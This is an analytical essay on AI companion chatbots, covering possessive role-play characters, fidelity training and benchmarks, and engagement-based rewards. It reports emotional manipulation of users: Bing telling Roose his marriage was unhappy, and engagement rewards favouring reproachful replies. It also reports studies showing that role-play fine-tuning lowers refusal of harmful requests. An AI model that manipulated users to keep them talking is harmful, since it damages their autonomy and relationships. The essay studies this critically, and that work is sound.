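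Psychologists have long known that rewarding a habit occasionally can make it more persistent than rewarding it every time. In classic experiments reported in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner recorded how pigeons pecked at a disc for grain under different rules. If grain arrived after an unpredictable number of pecks, the birds pecked fast and steadily. Animals rewarded only some of the time also tend to keep going longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. One explanation is that an animal used to long gaps between rewards can't easily tell when the rewards have stopped.

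When people apply this to chatbots, they often treat affection, in this case Rafe's, as the grain. In the calculation above, 98% of his replies aren't jealous, so if most of those are warm, Joanna is more like a pigeon that gets grain for almost every peck. The comparison works only if the rare tenderness after a quarrel is a different and stronger reward than his ordinary good humour. That is possible, but the pigeon results can't show whether it is true.

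A theory about abusive relationships fits this case better because it concerns occasional cruelty from someone who is otherwise loving. Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed in 1981 that a strong attachment can form when one partner has much more power and intermittently mistreats the other, treating them better in between. In interviews described in the University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims*, women recalled early happiness so intense that other relationships seemed pale in comparison. One said her partner would suddenly "switch", and she spent hours wondering what she had done to cause it. An older account by the psychologist Lenore Walker, summarised by EBSCO, describes a cycle in which tension builds, the abuser becomes violent, and the abuser is then loving and apologetic.

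To test their theory, Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, and again six months later. They measured each woman's attachment to her former partner, self-esteem and trauma symptoms. The intermittency of the abuse and changes in the balance of power were the strongest predictors of attachment after the separation. Attachment fell by about 27% between the interviews, according to the abstract. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at the second interview.

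This is a strong association, but every woman in the study had left an abusive relationship. Without a comparison group of women who had left non-abusive relationships, nobody can say whether a fall of 27% is unusually slow. The women also described the abuse after it had happened, so those who still felt attached may have remembered more of the good times. The *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* states that no theory of why victims bond with abusers is widely accepted, and the encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding* also warns that rigorous evidence is lacking.

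The idea that it applies to chatbots is therefore a hypothesis, and the cases differ greatly. Rafe can't hit Joanna, take her wages or follow her to her sister's house. She can close the app or rewrite him, which gives her more power over him than he has over her. The company could change or remove him, but that power is unlike a violent partner's, and a sulking chatbot isn't comparable to what those 75 women went through. A narrower hypothesis worth testing is that unpredictable coldness followed by warmth makes users more attached than steady warmth does. Researchers could randomly assign adults to one of two characters, identical except that one sometimes withdraws and makes up, and then measure how attached the users feel and whether they change any plans.

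### Knox and colleagues' map of causes

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account so far of how features like these might cause harm. The paper describes itself as conceptual. It identifies traits that seemed plausibly harmful, with examples from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. A diagram then links each trait to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. Each link is a testable hypothesis.

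By their definition, a companion harms a user if she is worse off overall than she would be without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose Rafe gets Joanna through a lonely winter, but she misses Hanne's party because of him. She may well be better off than she would be without Rafe, but she is worse off than she would be with a Rafe who wished her a good time at the party. The definition therefore counts this as harm, which is useful to designers because they can build the second Rafe. But it also sets a low bar for harm, because one can nearly always imagine a better product. A critic could fairly ask for evidence that the better Rafe would have kept her company just as well.

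One of the traits Knox and colleagues analyse in detail is the absence of natural endpoints. Software doesn't age or move to another city, and a company that earns money from continuing users has little reason to make it do so. Designers who work in short product cycles may never see what the third year of a relationship looks like. Users may not want an ending either. Knox and colleagues distinguish what a person wants now from what she wants on reflection, and compare the situation to offering a cigarette to a smoker who would like to quit. There are no settled customs for leaving a chatbot, so the user has to work out for herself how to do it and whether she should feel bad.

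Some users do feel bad. Knox and colleagues quote a post from around 2022 by a Replika user who had realised that the chatbot's existence depended on their conversations. The user worried about what would happen to the chatbot if they could no longer talk, and had been unable to face it for about a day. Knox and colleagues argue that such feelings can lead to harm because the user feels responsible for the companion's welfare, so leaving seems like abandonment, and the time and money spent on the companion are no longer available for other people. Replika's website has presented permanence as an attraction, with a testimonial from a customer who had found a "companion for life" (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025).

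An ending isn't always kinder, and the paper doesn't claim it is. Human relationships end in death and divorce, and children in the 1990s were upset when their neglected Tamagotchis died. Another trait on the list is vulnerability to product sunsetting, meaning a company can withdraw a companion while people are still attached to it. The relationship then stops without an ending, as *Love of Life* did. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could instead plan a gradual or narrative conclusion, but whether users would accept one is an open question.

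The other relevant trait is high attachment anxiety, which in people is a persistent fear that a partner will leave or doesn't care enough. A companion with this trait would be needy, hostile when the user is unavailable, or emotionally manipulative when she spends time with others. The paper's main example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When Roose mentioned that he and his wife had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, Bing replied that the dinner had been boring and that he wasn't happily married, because he was really in love with the chatbot.

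Bing was a search assistant, and Roose hadn't chosen it as a romantic character, so a model can evidently produce such lines without a creator asking for them. Knox and colleagues suggest several possible sources. Training for engagement might favour clinging replies if they keep people typing. Models presumably learn from a lot of text that contains jealousy, both in online forums and in dramatic fiction. Designers may want a character to seem believable, and users may choose insecure, controlling characters because they admire them in stories. Rafe's behaviour can be explained without these less certain causes, since his creator typed the word *possessive*. But if they also contribute, deleting the word might not be enough to change how he behaves.

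The harms proposed in the paper follow the same course as Joanna's case. A user sees her friends less to avoid upsetting the companion, and her friendships suffer. Constantly reassuring the companion tires her out. Younger users may learn that this is how partners behave. The paper's alternative is a companion that tells the user to enjoy her time with friends and that it will be there when she gets back. A test of fidelity would mark almost exactly this cheerful reply as a mistake by Rafe.

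A good companion may still need to object to some things. Knox and colleagues also list unconditional amiability as a possible harm, since a companion that stays warm however badly the user behaves may leave the user less able to tolerate friction with people. Rafe would need to be upset by different things. He could be angry when Joanna insults him, for example, and still be glad that she has Hanne.

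The diagram largely leaves out connections between traits, for reasons given in a footnote. For a character taken from fiction, the combination of jealousy and a story with no ending may matter more than either alone. A calm companion with no ending might become a long habit, like a diary. Jealous characters whose stories end are familiar from novels. When a jealous character's story has no ending, the user has to end it herself, and he is likely to beg her not to.

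## How training for fidelity to a character works and what it leaves out

A general-purpose chatbot can play Heathcliff from a short description, but it may not play him well. *ACTOR* (2026) gives an example from another story, in which two characters discuss a model of a dome. In the scene written by a small general-purpose language model, one character addressed himself by name, both declared their shared purpose, and they then described almost the same handshake twice. A language model with extra training on novels included a question about the dome's shape. Developers train for fidelity because of failures like the first scene, where the handshakes and declarations of shared purpose would be out of character for Heathcliff.

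The best documented methods come from research, and a commercial app may train its characters differently.

### From a novel to a trained character

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) calls the project one of the largest and most complete of its kind. The team started from the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads list of the best books ever, obtained the text of 771, and used a language model to turn these into data on 17,966 characters and 29,798 conversations.

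The model processes each book roughly a chapter at a time. For every important event, it writes a summary and copies the conversations, adding where the characters are and what each wants. The speech comes from the book, but the model may infer the accompanying thoughts and gestures. It then matches different names for the same person, so that Lord Snow and Jon Snow count as one character. Finally, it writes a profile of each character's background, personality, motives, relationships and development.

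For the scene in which Heathcliff shows Catherine his almanac, for example, the scenario would say that she is expecting Edgar Linton and that Heathcliff wants her to spend the afternoon with him. His profile would describe him as proud, resentful and devoted to her. The dialogue would include her question about the sense of all the crosses and dots, and his answer, "To show that I do take notice."

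Each conversation provides several training examples, one for each character. In Heathcliff's example, the model reads his profile, the scenario and everything said up to Catherine's question, and training makes Brontë's answer more probable. The standard way to write this goal is as the log-likelihood of the character's lines:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t \in T_c} \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} \log p_\theta\left(w_{t,k} \mid i_c,\, m_1, \dots, m_{t-1},\, w_{t,1}, \dots, w_{t,k-1}\right)$$

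Here $c$ is the character, in this case Heathcliff, and $T_c$ is the set of turns in which he speaks. The instruction $i_c$ contains his profile and the scenario, and $m_1$ to $m_{t-1}$ are all the messages before turn $t$, including Catherine's. His line at turn $t$ has $n_t$ words, and $w_{t,k}$ is the $k$th. The model assigns this word the probability $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to make the total as large as possible.

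The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certainty and more negative for less likely events. Suppose the model at first gives the word "notice" a probability of 0.1. The word then contributes −2.3 to the total, and if training raises its probability to 0.5, it contributes −0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

Catherine's lines appear in this example only as context. In the novel the almanac annoys her, as Brontë intended, but her annoyance does not lower the score for what Heathcliff said. So the model learns to say what the author's character said, and it gets a full score even for things he said to hurt someone.

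Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 model in this way, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one can portray jealousy very well. In one test scene it played Lysa Arryn, from George R. R. Martin's *A Storm of Swords*, who suspects her niece Sansa of kissing the man she loves. Lysa calls the girl a liar, flies into a rage and threatens to push her out of a door high in a castle, much as she does in the book. The same model also played Sansa, so no real person was being threatened.

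### How a judge scores the performance

To test a model, Wang and colleagues have it play every character in a scene for up to 20 turns. A second model, acting as a literary critic, compares the result with the profiles and the original conversation. For each of four dimensions, it lists the flaws it finds and rates each flaw from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

| Dimension | Question for the critic | Examples of flaws |
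|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Do the characters seem human? | Says every feeling aloud; behaves like a helpful AI assistant when the character wouldn't |
| Character fidelity | Do they match their profiles in the book? | Uses the wrong vocabulary; makes decisions that conflict with the character's personality |
| Storyline quality | Does the conversation develop naturally? | Repeats itself; contradicts itself |
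| Storyline consistency | Do reactions match the original scene? | Shows a different emotion or attitude |

For each dimension, the score is 100 minus five times the total severity, plus 1.5 points for each message because longer scenes give the critic more to find fault with.

Wang and colleagues found that such a critic's preferences agreed with those of human raters 68.6% of the time. A simple count of words and phrases shared with the original dialogue agreed with them more often, 75.3% of the time. The human raters could also see the original conversations, so they too were judging resemblance, not whether they would enjoy the character's company.

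In one scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth tells her father about her feelings for Mr Darcy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Mr Bennet as concerned and affectionate, and the critic marked his tenderness as a flaw of severity 3 because it wasn't typical of him in the book. This was too harsh, because although Mr Bennet is usually sarcastic, he also begs Elizabeth not to marry a man she can't respect. A judge that knows a character mainly by his most famous trait may penalize a portrayal that shows other sides of him.

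None of the four dimensions accounts for a real user. The closest is an item that penalises characters for failing to understand other people's thoughts and feelings. But a possessive man may look hurt because he understands that it will make a woman feel guilty. Wang and colleagues drew on problems that came up when real people talked to characters, but used them to work out what makes a performance bad.

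Other recent work mostly changes what the model has to match. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) describes the Fandom Benchmark, in which a model predicts what a character will do next in 5,141 scenes from series such as *A Game of Thrones*. A prediction gets 100 points if it agrees with the story, 50 if it is neutral and 0 if it contradicts the story. If a jealous husband in the story reads his wife's letters, predicting that he will read them earns 100 points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) lists six earlier benchmarks and observes that they primarily test whether a model behaves consistently with a target identity or description.

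The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) deals more with product concerns. It says a role-play model should follow a character without elaborate instructions, produce stable replies, draw on knowledge of its fictional world and run cheaply. These four aims are sensible, but none concerns the model's effect on the person using it.

Someone who wants convincing characters for a video game could reasonably use any of these acting benchmarks. The omission matters when a developer uses such a score as the goal for a companion. Two users might have the same conversation with Rafe, after which one goes to the party and the other cancels. The score would be the same for both, because it depends only on the text and the source material.

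### Rewarding the more faithful reply

Copying an author's lines only works for situations the author wrote about. Brontë, for example, never wrote what Heathcliff would say to a woman who tells him she has plans for Saturday. To handle new situations, developers can use preference training, in which the model writes several replies and a judge decides which are better. The judge may be either a general model given a rubric or a reward model, which is trained specifically to score replies.

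*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) compares reward models on seven aspects of role-playing. General-purpose reward models, which developers train mostly to recognise helpful, accurate and safe answers, proved unreliable on dialogue that depends on a persona, so the paper introduces a specialised model. This is a reasonable solution for role-play, but it could weaken safety, because a model that scores only role-playing performance would not also reward safe answers.

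Some rewards follow the source even more closely. *Character-R1* (2026) rewards a model for looking up the character's relevant attributes, such as beliefs and secrets, before it replies. It also rewards resemblance to a reference text.

Most methods of this kind pursue a goal that Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, write as follows, with slightly fuller notation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

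In this formula, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that reply. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over conversations and replies. The model being trained is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before training. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that movement. The best possible solution multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to one.

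### Two replies from Heathcliff

Suppose Joanna tries a Heathcliff chatbot and tells it she is seeing friends on Saturday. The model could give a possessive reply or a generous one. A judge scores both for character fidelity using the *CoSER* method, without the length bonus, which is the same for each. The replies, the judge's findings and all the numbers are invented.

| | Possessive reply | Generous reply |
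|---|---|---|
| What Heathcliff says | "They had you last Saturday too. I keep count, if you do not." | "Go, and stay as late as you like. I want to hear who made you laugh." |
| Flaws (severity) | A little too neat for him (1) | Pleased about her absence, which conflicts with his personality (4); too mild for his way of speaking (3) |
| Fidelity score | 100 − 5 × 1 = 95 | 100 − 5 × 7 = 65 |

The judge is right about the character. In *Wuthering Heights*, Heathcliff marks on an almanac which evenings Catherine spends with the Lintons and which she spends with him, so he would not want to hear that she had a lovely evening at their house.

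Training can turn a difference in scores that looks modest into something the character does almost every time. Dividing the scores by 100 gives rewards of 0.95 and 0.65. If these are the only two replies available, the original model is equally likely to give either, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then ideal training makes the possessive reply $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, times as likely as the generous one, so it appears about 95% of the time. With a much heavier penalty on change, such as a $\beta$ of 1, it appears 57% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution exactly, and a real model has far more than two possible replies.

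The calculation doesn't account for Joanna's Saturday. A developer could also score the same replies for their effect on her, which might reverse their ranking.

### Lost character growth

Heathcliff does eventually lose interest in revenge, but many methods for building characters handle this kind of change badly. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArcANE* that most benchmarks treat a character as fixed, so they built one that follows characters as they develop. It contains 570 arcs for 87 characters in 19 novels, and each arc traces one change in a character's values, motives or relationships. The test puts a character in the same situation at different points in the story. In one example, a man who used to bully Harry Potter comes back ten years later to ask for help. Harry as he is early in the series should refuse, Harry from later in the series should hesitate, and Harry at the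 final stage should agree.

All six models that Song and colleagues tested did best when given a summary of the character's arc up to the relevant chapter. They scored 2.2 to 8.4 points higher than with the best alternative, such as passages from the novel. In a further test, two of three models did nearly as well with only a brief hint naming the type of change and the stage the character had reached. So a developer may not need much text to tell a model that Rafe is less suspicious than he used to be.

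Training for fidelity at each stage was less successful at teaching development across stages. The largest model Song and colleagues trained rose from 50.0 to 57.3 after learning from correct replies, to 60.2 after preference training, and to 68.2 after further training with a reward for matching the right stage. A separate score measures whether the replies move along the character's arc in the right direction. After the last round of training, this score rose by 5.7 points according to one judge but fell by 5.0 and 5.8 according to two others. The reward covered only one stage at a time, and Song and colleagues conclude that learning progression will require a reward for the whole trajectory.

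Even a perfect character arc would be faithful only to the author's plan. Heathcliff gets worse for most of *Wuthering Heights*, so a chatbot that followed his development accurately would go from marking an almanac to ruining a household. Deaths, marriages and about twenty years of revenge change him, and Joanna can't easily supply any of these. Song and colleagues leave a user's influence on the character to future work.

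A simpler problem is that Rafe can lose the progress he makes. His description says that he trusts no one but Joanna. Suppose that over a month of conversations he comes to like Hanne and suggests a birthday present for her. This change exists only in the chat history and whatever Joanna has pinned. If she opens a new chat, or if the history becomes too long for the oldest messages to fit in the prompt, the model may have only the original description to go on. Rafe will then be suspicious of Hanne again, and Joanna will have to persuade him a second time.

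A training set can also lose a character's growth. The *CoSER* instructions ask for a character's development in the profile, but Wang and colleagues keep the last 10% of each book's plot out of the training data to use for testing. A model trained on *Wuthering Heights* this way would be trained on Heathcliff's revenge but not on the scene in which he gives it up. *OSPD* (2026), which reuses the *CoSER* data to train consistent personas, sorts its information about each character under five headings, such as personality and history. In a manual check, 94% of 200 character summaries accurately preserved the character's most salient traits, which for Heathcliff would surely include his possessiveness.

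Scoring for consistency can add to the problem. *CoSER*'s critics deduct points for inconsistent or rapidly changing personality traits. Rafe stopped being jealous over a month, for good reasons. But a judge who saw only 20 messages and Rafe's original description would find the change inexplicable, and would probably mark him down for it.

Consistency scores do address a real fault. Song and colleagues cite reports of characters gradually losing their personality and giving generic replies even when their description is still in the prompt. It can be hard to tell from a short extract whether Rafe has become kinder or just blander.

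### How well models play villains

If training for fidelity makes characters crueller, a model's safety training might hold them back. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents some evidence that it does, but treats this restraint as a problem to solve.

Researchers sorted the characters in *CoSER* scenes into four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in George R. R. Martin's novels. They then tested leading models of 2025 on 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to act as an expert actor. A judge scored the results for fidelity alone, using the formula $S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$, where $D$ is the total deductions for inconsistencies, $D_m$ is the largest single deduction and $T$ is the number of turns the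 character speaks.

| Moral level | Share of all characters in the dataset | Mean fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The biggest drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily being malicious. Rewording the instructions didn't change the pattern, and neither did letting models reason before they answered.

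Yi and colleagues also describe how the performances fail. In one scene the queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and shoving. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of calculated smiles and provocations, and the judge deducted half as many points from it as from Claude.

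They attribute the problem to safety training, which discourages models from being deceitful or manipulative. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, and some of its figures fit the explanation poorly. Among villains, loyalty received a higher average penalty (3.74) than cruelty (3.33) or manipulativeness (3.39), although safety training presumably doesn't discourage loyalty. Only 23 of the villains were loyal, but the 110 loyal paragons also had a higher penalty (3.43) than the cruel villains. Part of the difficulty may be that some traits are harder to write.

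The second row of the table is probably the most relevant to companions. A jealous but devoted romantic hero like Rafe would usually count as flawed but good, and models play such characters almost as well as they play saints, so whatever makes models bad at villains does little to protect Joanna from him. Getting better at villains could also make matters worse for a user, because a character who has learned to manipulate her with calculated smiles is harder to recognise as unpleasant than one who shouts insults.

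### What role-play training does to safety

Zhao and colleagues studied how role-play training affects safety. They fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, separately for each of 95 characters. The average role-play score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the proportion of harmful requests the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. One model went along with a harmful request in the playful manner of the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*.

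Models playing villains refused the fewest harmful requests. The model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5%, and the one playing Gaston, the vain suitor in *Beauty and the Beast* who won't accept Belle's rejection, refused 44.7%. The one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. Earlier researchers had found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety, so role-play may not account for the whole drop in refusals. But the large differences between characters suggest that the choice of character matters too.

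Zhao and colleagues then tried to keep the acting and recover the safety. Their method, SaRFT, first looks for risky training examples. It gives the original model one instruction to play the role and another to play the role unsafely, and compares how much each raises the probability of the example. If the unsafe instruction raises it more, the example counts as risky. Training then minimises two terms:

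$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, falls as the model gets better at the role. The second, $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$, rises if the model's behaviour on the risky examples moves away from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

In a test with ten characters, ordinary fine-tuning reduced LLaMA's average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests from 95% to 73%. SaRFT kept it at 87%, with a slightly higher role-play score than ordinary fine-tuning (26.91 against 26.62). Small Qwen and Gemma models also stayed safer with SaRFT and played their roles almost as well. The researchers didn't test any model with more than 9 billion parameters, so much larger ones might behave differently.

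Safety here means refusing requests that nobody should fulfil. When Joanna mentions the party, she isn't asking for anything harmful, so Rafe has nothing to refuse. By this measure, a Gaston who refused to explain how to make a weapon but sulked until Belle cancelled her plans would count as safe.

*RoleCDE* (2026) covers a wider range of conflicts, testing and training models on decisions in which values conflict. It describes standard role-play benchmarks as measuring surface-level fidelity. These decisions are closer to Rafe's choice between his pride and Joanna's evening.

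### The actor and the scene partner

Wang and colleagues call their method given-circumstance acting, after the teaching of the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski. The comparison with acting raises a good objection to blaming fidelity for any of this, since actors have always played cruel parts faithfully without being cruel to each other. A man playing Othello smothers Desdemona every night while making sure that the actress can breathe, and his performance is no worse for it. By this argument, a model should be able to play Heathcliff just as thoroughly while looking after Joanna.

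A model can probably be trained to play a character faithfully without harming the user, at least some of the time. SaRFT shows that adding a second goal doesn't have to spoil the performance, although that goal was only to refuse harmful requests. A faithful character is therefore not necessarily bad for the user.

But the actor's care for his colleague comes from rehearsals, ordinary decency and the fact that she can complain to the director, not from Shakespeare's lines. Training on the lines alone would teach a model the smothering without the precautions. A general model may retain some kindness from earlier training, but that kindness can count as a mistake in fidelity scoring, as it did with Mr Bennet.

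The actress has also read the play, so she knows what is coming. Most of what keeps her safe, such as where the actor puts his hands, doesn't change the lines the audience hears. Rafe and Heathcliff have only words, so any care they take of Joanna has to show in the same sentences that the judge scores for fidelity to the character.

This still leaves Heathcliff a lot of room. He could tell Joanna, "Go, then. I have the dogs for company." The reply is proud, ungracious and quite like him, but he doesn't ask her to stay. A judge might give it 90 for fidelity. Because the possessive reply gets 95, training for fidelity alone would still push the model towards that reply, in which he counts her Saturdays.

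## Why people choose possessive characters and what engagement rewards

A developer could answer that Joanna chose this. Character.AI offers millions of characters, many of them pleasant, and she picked Rafe, a man described as possessive. If many people make the same choice, a company that made Rafe gentler would be taking away what its users came for.

The best evidence about what people choose comes from Kieserman and colleagues, who collected the descriptions of 5,761,412 Character.AI chatbots by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. They started from a list the site published, then added the other public characters on those creators' pages. They took two samples to read closely. One combines the 1,000 English-language characters with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, a total of 1,468 because the lists overlap. The other contains 1,000 English-language characters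 picked at random. The median popular character had about 29 million exchanges with users, and the median random one had about 800.

The researchers then labelled the relationship each description set up between the character and the user. "Unhealthy attachment" covered controlling or coercive behaviour, which they usually recognised from words such as *jealous*, *possessive* and *obsessive*. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on power imbalance, perhaps because few creators state it in one word. The team used a language model to identify simpler facts, such as a character's gender, after comparing its answers with human ones for 149 characters.

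| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship, or the hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| The mafia or other organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

Unhealthy attachment is twice as common among the popular characters as in the random sample. Some of the difference arises because popular characters are more often romantic, and possessiveness mostly turns up in romances. But the random sample has 9 possessive characters for every 51 intimate ones, so if popular characters differed only in being more romantic, about 11% of them would be possessive, rather than the actual 18%.

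This still doesn't show that possessiveness makes a character popular. The most popular characters may come from experienced creators who write longer descriptions, which are more likely to include a word like *jealous*. The site may also recommend characters that already have many chats, which would bring them more chats whatever their personality. And possessiveness isn't required for popularity, since 82% of the popular characters don't have the label.

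The samples have gaps too. The site's list left out some popular characters, including impersonations of Elon Musk and much of Harry Potter, and the researchers could only partly make up for this. They read only the descriptions, so they leave to future work whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot. The popularity figures are also hard to interpret. A character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had 134 million exchanges, which could come from many people who each tried one scene or from far fewer who talked to him every night.

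### The reasons users give

Kieserman and her colleagues also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities to learn what people wanted from these characters. Many posters wanted romance, and some wanted it to be difficult. One complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment, when the user had hoped she would fall in love slowly. A character who resists gives the user something to do, and one creator in the random sample made this the whole plot, describing a man who is abusive and doesn't love you until you find a way to change his mind. Readers have long enjoyed dangerous men in novels, but here users can win the man over themselves.

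Other people simply wanted to play. They continued favourite stories, tried alternative plots, or put a troubled television character through therapy. One writer liked that the chatbot was unpredictable, because the ideas were no longer all the writer's own. Tomlinson (2026), in *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape*, found similar reasons in online discussions among players of three video games and users of two chatbot apps. Character.AI users described the app in fan fiction terms, and one called it "interactive Wattpad", after a site where people share stories. They liked being able to steer the plot without being judged or having to find a time that suited everybody. One user who was writing a romance with a video game character wanted the kind of fidelity that researchers measure. The user tried to make him as accurate as possible and loved it when he said something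 that felt true to the original.

Control matters to some people for more serious reasons. A Reddit user role-played situations that had set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt with a chatbot. The user described this as an important part of recovery and a way to work on better strategies. Similarly, a woman who has trouble standing up to a possessive partner might practise on Rafe, but this wouldn't help her if he gave in at once. Another user was trying to teach the model that real relationships aren't always happy.

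Some people also wanted to feel loved or looked after, which they had never experienced. This may explain some of the appeal of jealousy. Many of the romantic descriptions made the user the sole object of attention or desire, and a jealous man notices when the user is out. Lee and Joseph, who studied 2.1 million greetings, found that creators often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. In such a story, the powerful man's jealousy gives the user some power over him. But this is speculation, since none of these studies asked a representative group of users why they had chosen a possessive character.

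In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman says the chatbots "generally appear to be more similar to fan fiction" than to a replacement for companionship. According to the paper, the most popular characters set up situations much narrower than a lasting partnership, so laws designed for artificial partners could miss what most people are doing. This supports the view that users know they are in a story.

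For the same study, the researchers also collected 830 posts about what users called "addiction", some with screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One person had skipped classes. Another had averaged almost seven hours a day, hoping to cure their loneliness, and ended up lonelier. A third was grateful because the app had drawn them away from more damaging addictions. The researchers found these posts by searching for the word "addiction", so the posts can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that people can treat a character as fiction and still spend too long with him.

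### Wanting the scene and wanting the man

People can enjoy a frightening character on a haunted-house ride without wanting to live with him. Similarly, when someone picks a possessive character for an evening, the company learns something about what they wanted that evening, not what they want from an ongoing companion. Joanna chose Rafe because of a ballroom and a duke. Hanne's birthday hadn't come up, so her choice isn't evidence of what she thinks about it.

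What she wants probably depends on who Rafe is jealous of, how often it happens and whether she can stop it. She might like him to be jealous of a duke but not of a friend. She might enjoy a quarrel on some days but not before an early meeting, or only if Rafe drops the subject when she tells him to. Character.AI's form has no field for these preferences, and an upvote doesn't record them.

Some people do want a possessive character as an ongoing companion. Ayrin asked for her ChatGPT boyfriend to be possessive, and she was an adult who knew what she was asking for. It would be patronising to assume that everyone like her has made a mistake. But message counts don't distinguish people like her from those who only wanted a possessive character in a scene. A developer who treats those counts as evidence of demand for possessive partners would be giving many users a companion they never asked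 for.

### How engagement becomes a reward

Companies can count what users do without asking what they want. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai turned such counts into a reward signal. The researchers assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. They had already given their model extra training on novels and other literature, because they found that ordinary conversational data made replies bland.

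They then trained a second, smaller model to predict which replies would keep a user talking. It needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies, and the app's records supplied these automatically. One way to label them was as follows:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sends at least } K \text{ more messages after reply } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for the chatbot's $i$th reply, and the developer chooses $K$. If $K$ is 1, a reply counts as engaging when the user answers it at all. The second model learns to estimate the probability that $y_i$ is 1, given the reply and the conversation before it. During a chat, the main model drafts several replies (four in the early tests), and the app sends the one with the highest estimate. This changes which replies the user sees without changing the main model.

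Suppose Joanna types that she is off to bed. If Rafe wishes her goodnight, she puts the phone down, and his reply is labelled 0 because she didn't answer it. If he says that everyone leaves him in the end, she'll probably type "oh, don't be like that", and his reply is labelled 1.

Picking from several drafts can make a rare kind of reply much more common. Suppose one draft in ten is reproachful, and the second model picks a reproachful draft whenever there is one. The chance that at least one of four drafts is reproachful is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, so Joanna would get more than three times as many reproaches as the main model would give her on its own.

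In live tests, Irvine and colleagues compared users who received replies selected this way with users who received unselected replies. When the second model was trained on 24 million examples, people sent about 50% more messages per session. The best version raised that figure by up to 70%, and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. These results don't show that the characters became more reproachful, since they may instead have become funnier or better at remembering what the user had just said.

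Some of the other signals in the paper show more directly what users think of a reply. Chai has a button that asks for a different reply, and it invites users to rate 5% of replies with stars. Irvine and colleagues tried both as sources of labels. If Joanna rejects a sulky reply and asks for another, the system can learn that she didn't want it, but if she answers it, even in irritation, her answer counts in the reply's favour.

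The Chai paper is more than three years old, and companies publish little about what they reward today. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, shows that engagement remains a goal. After a launch in July 2024, the company compared eight new models with a baseline in seven-day tests. Seven of them increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement, which presumably means how many people used them and how much, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. The report also assesses safety and how well the models follow a character's instructions, so engagement wasn't the only measure. Measuring engagement to judge a model is also different from using it as the reward in training. But a seven-day test favours whatever keeps people talking that week, and it would end before a change like Rafe's, who took about three weeks to turn from a character in a drama into somebody Joanna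 told about her day.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

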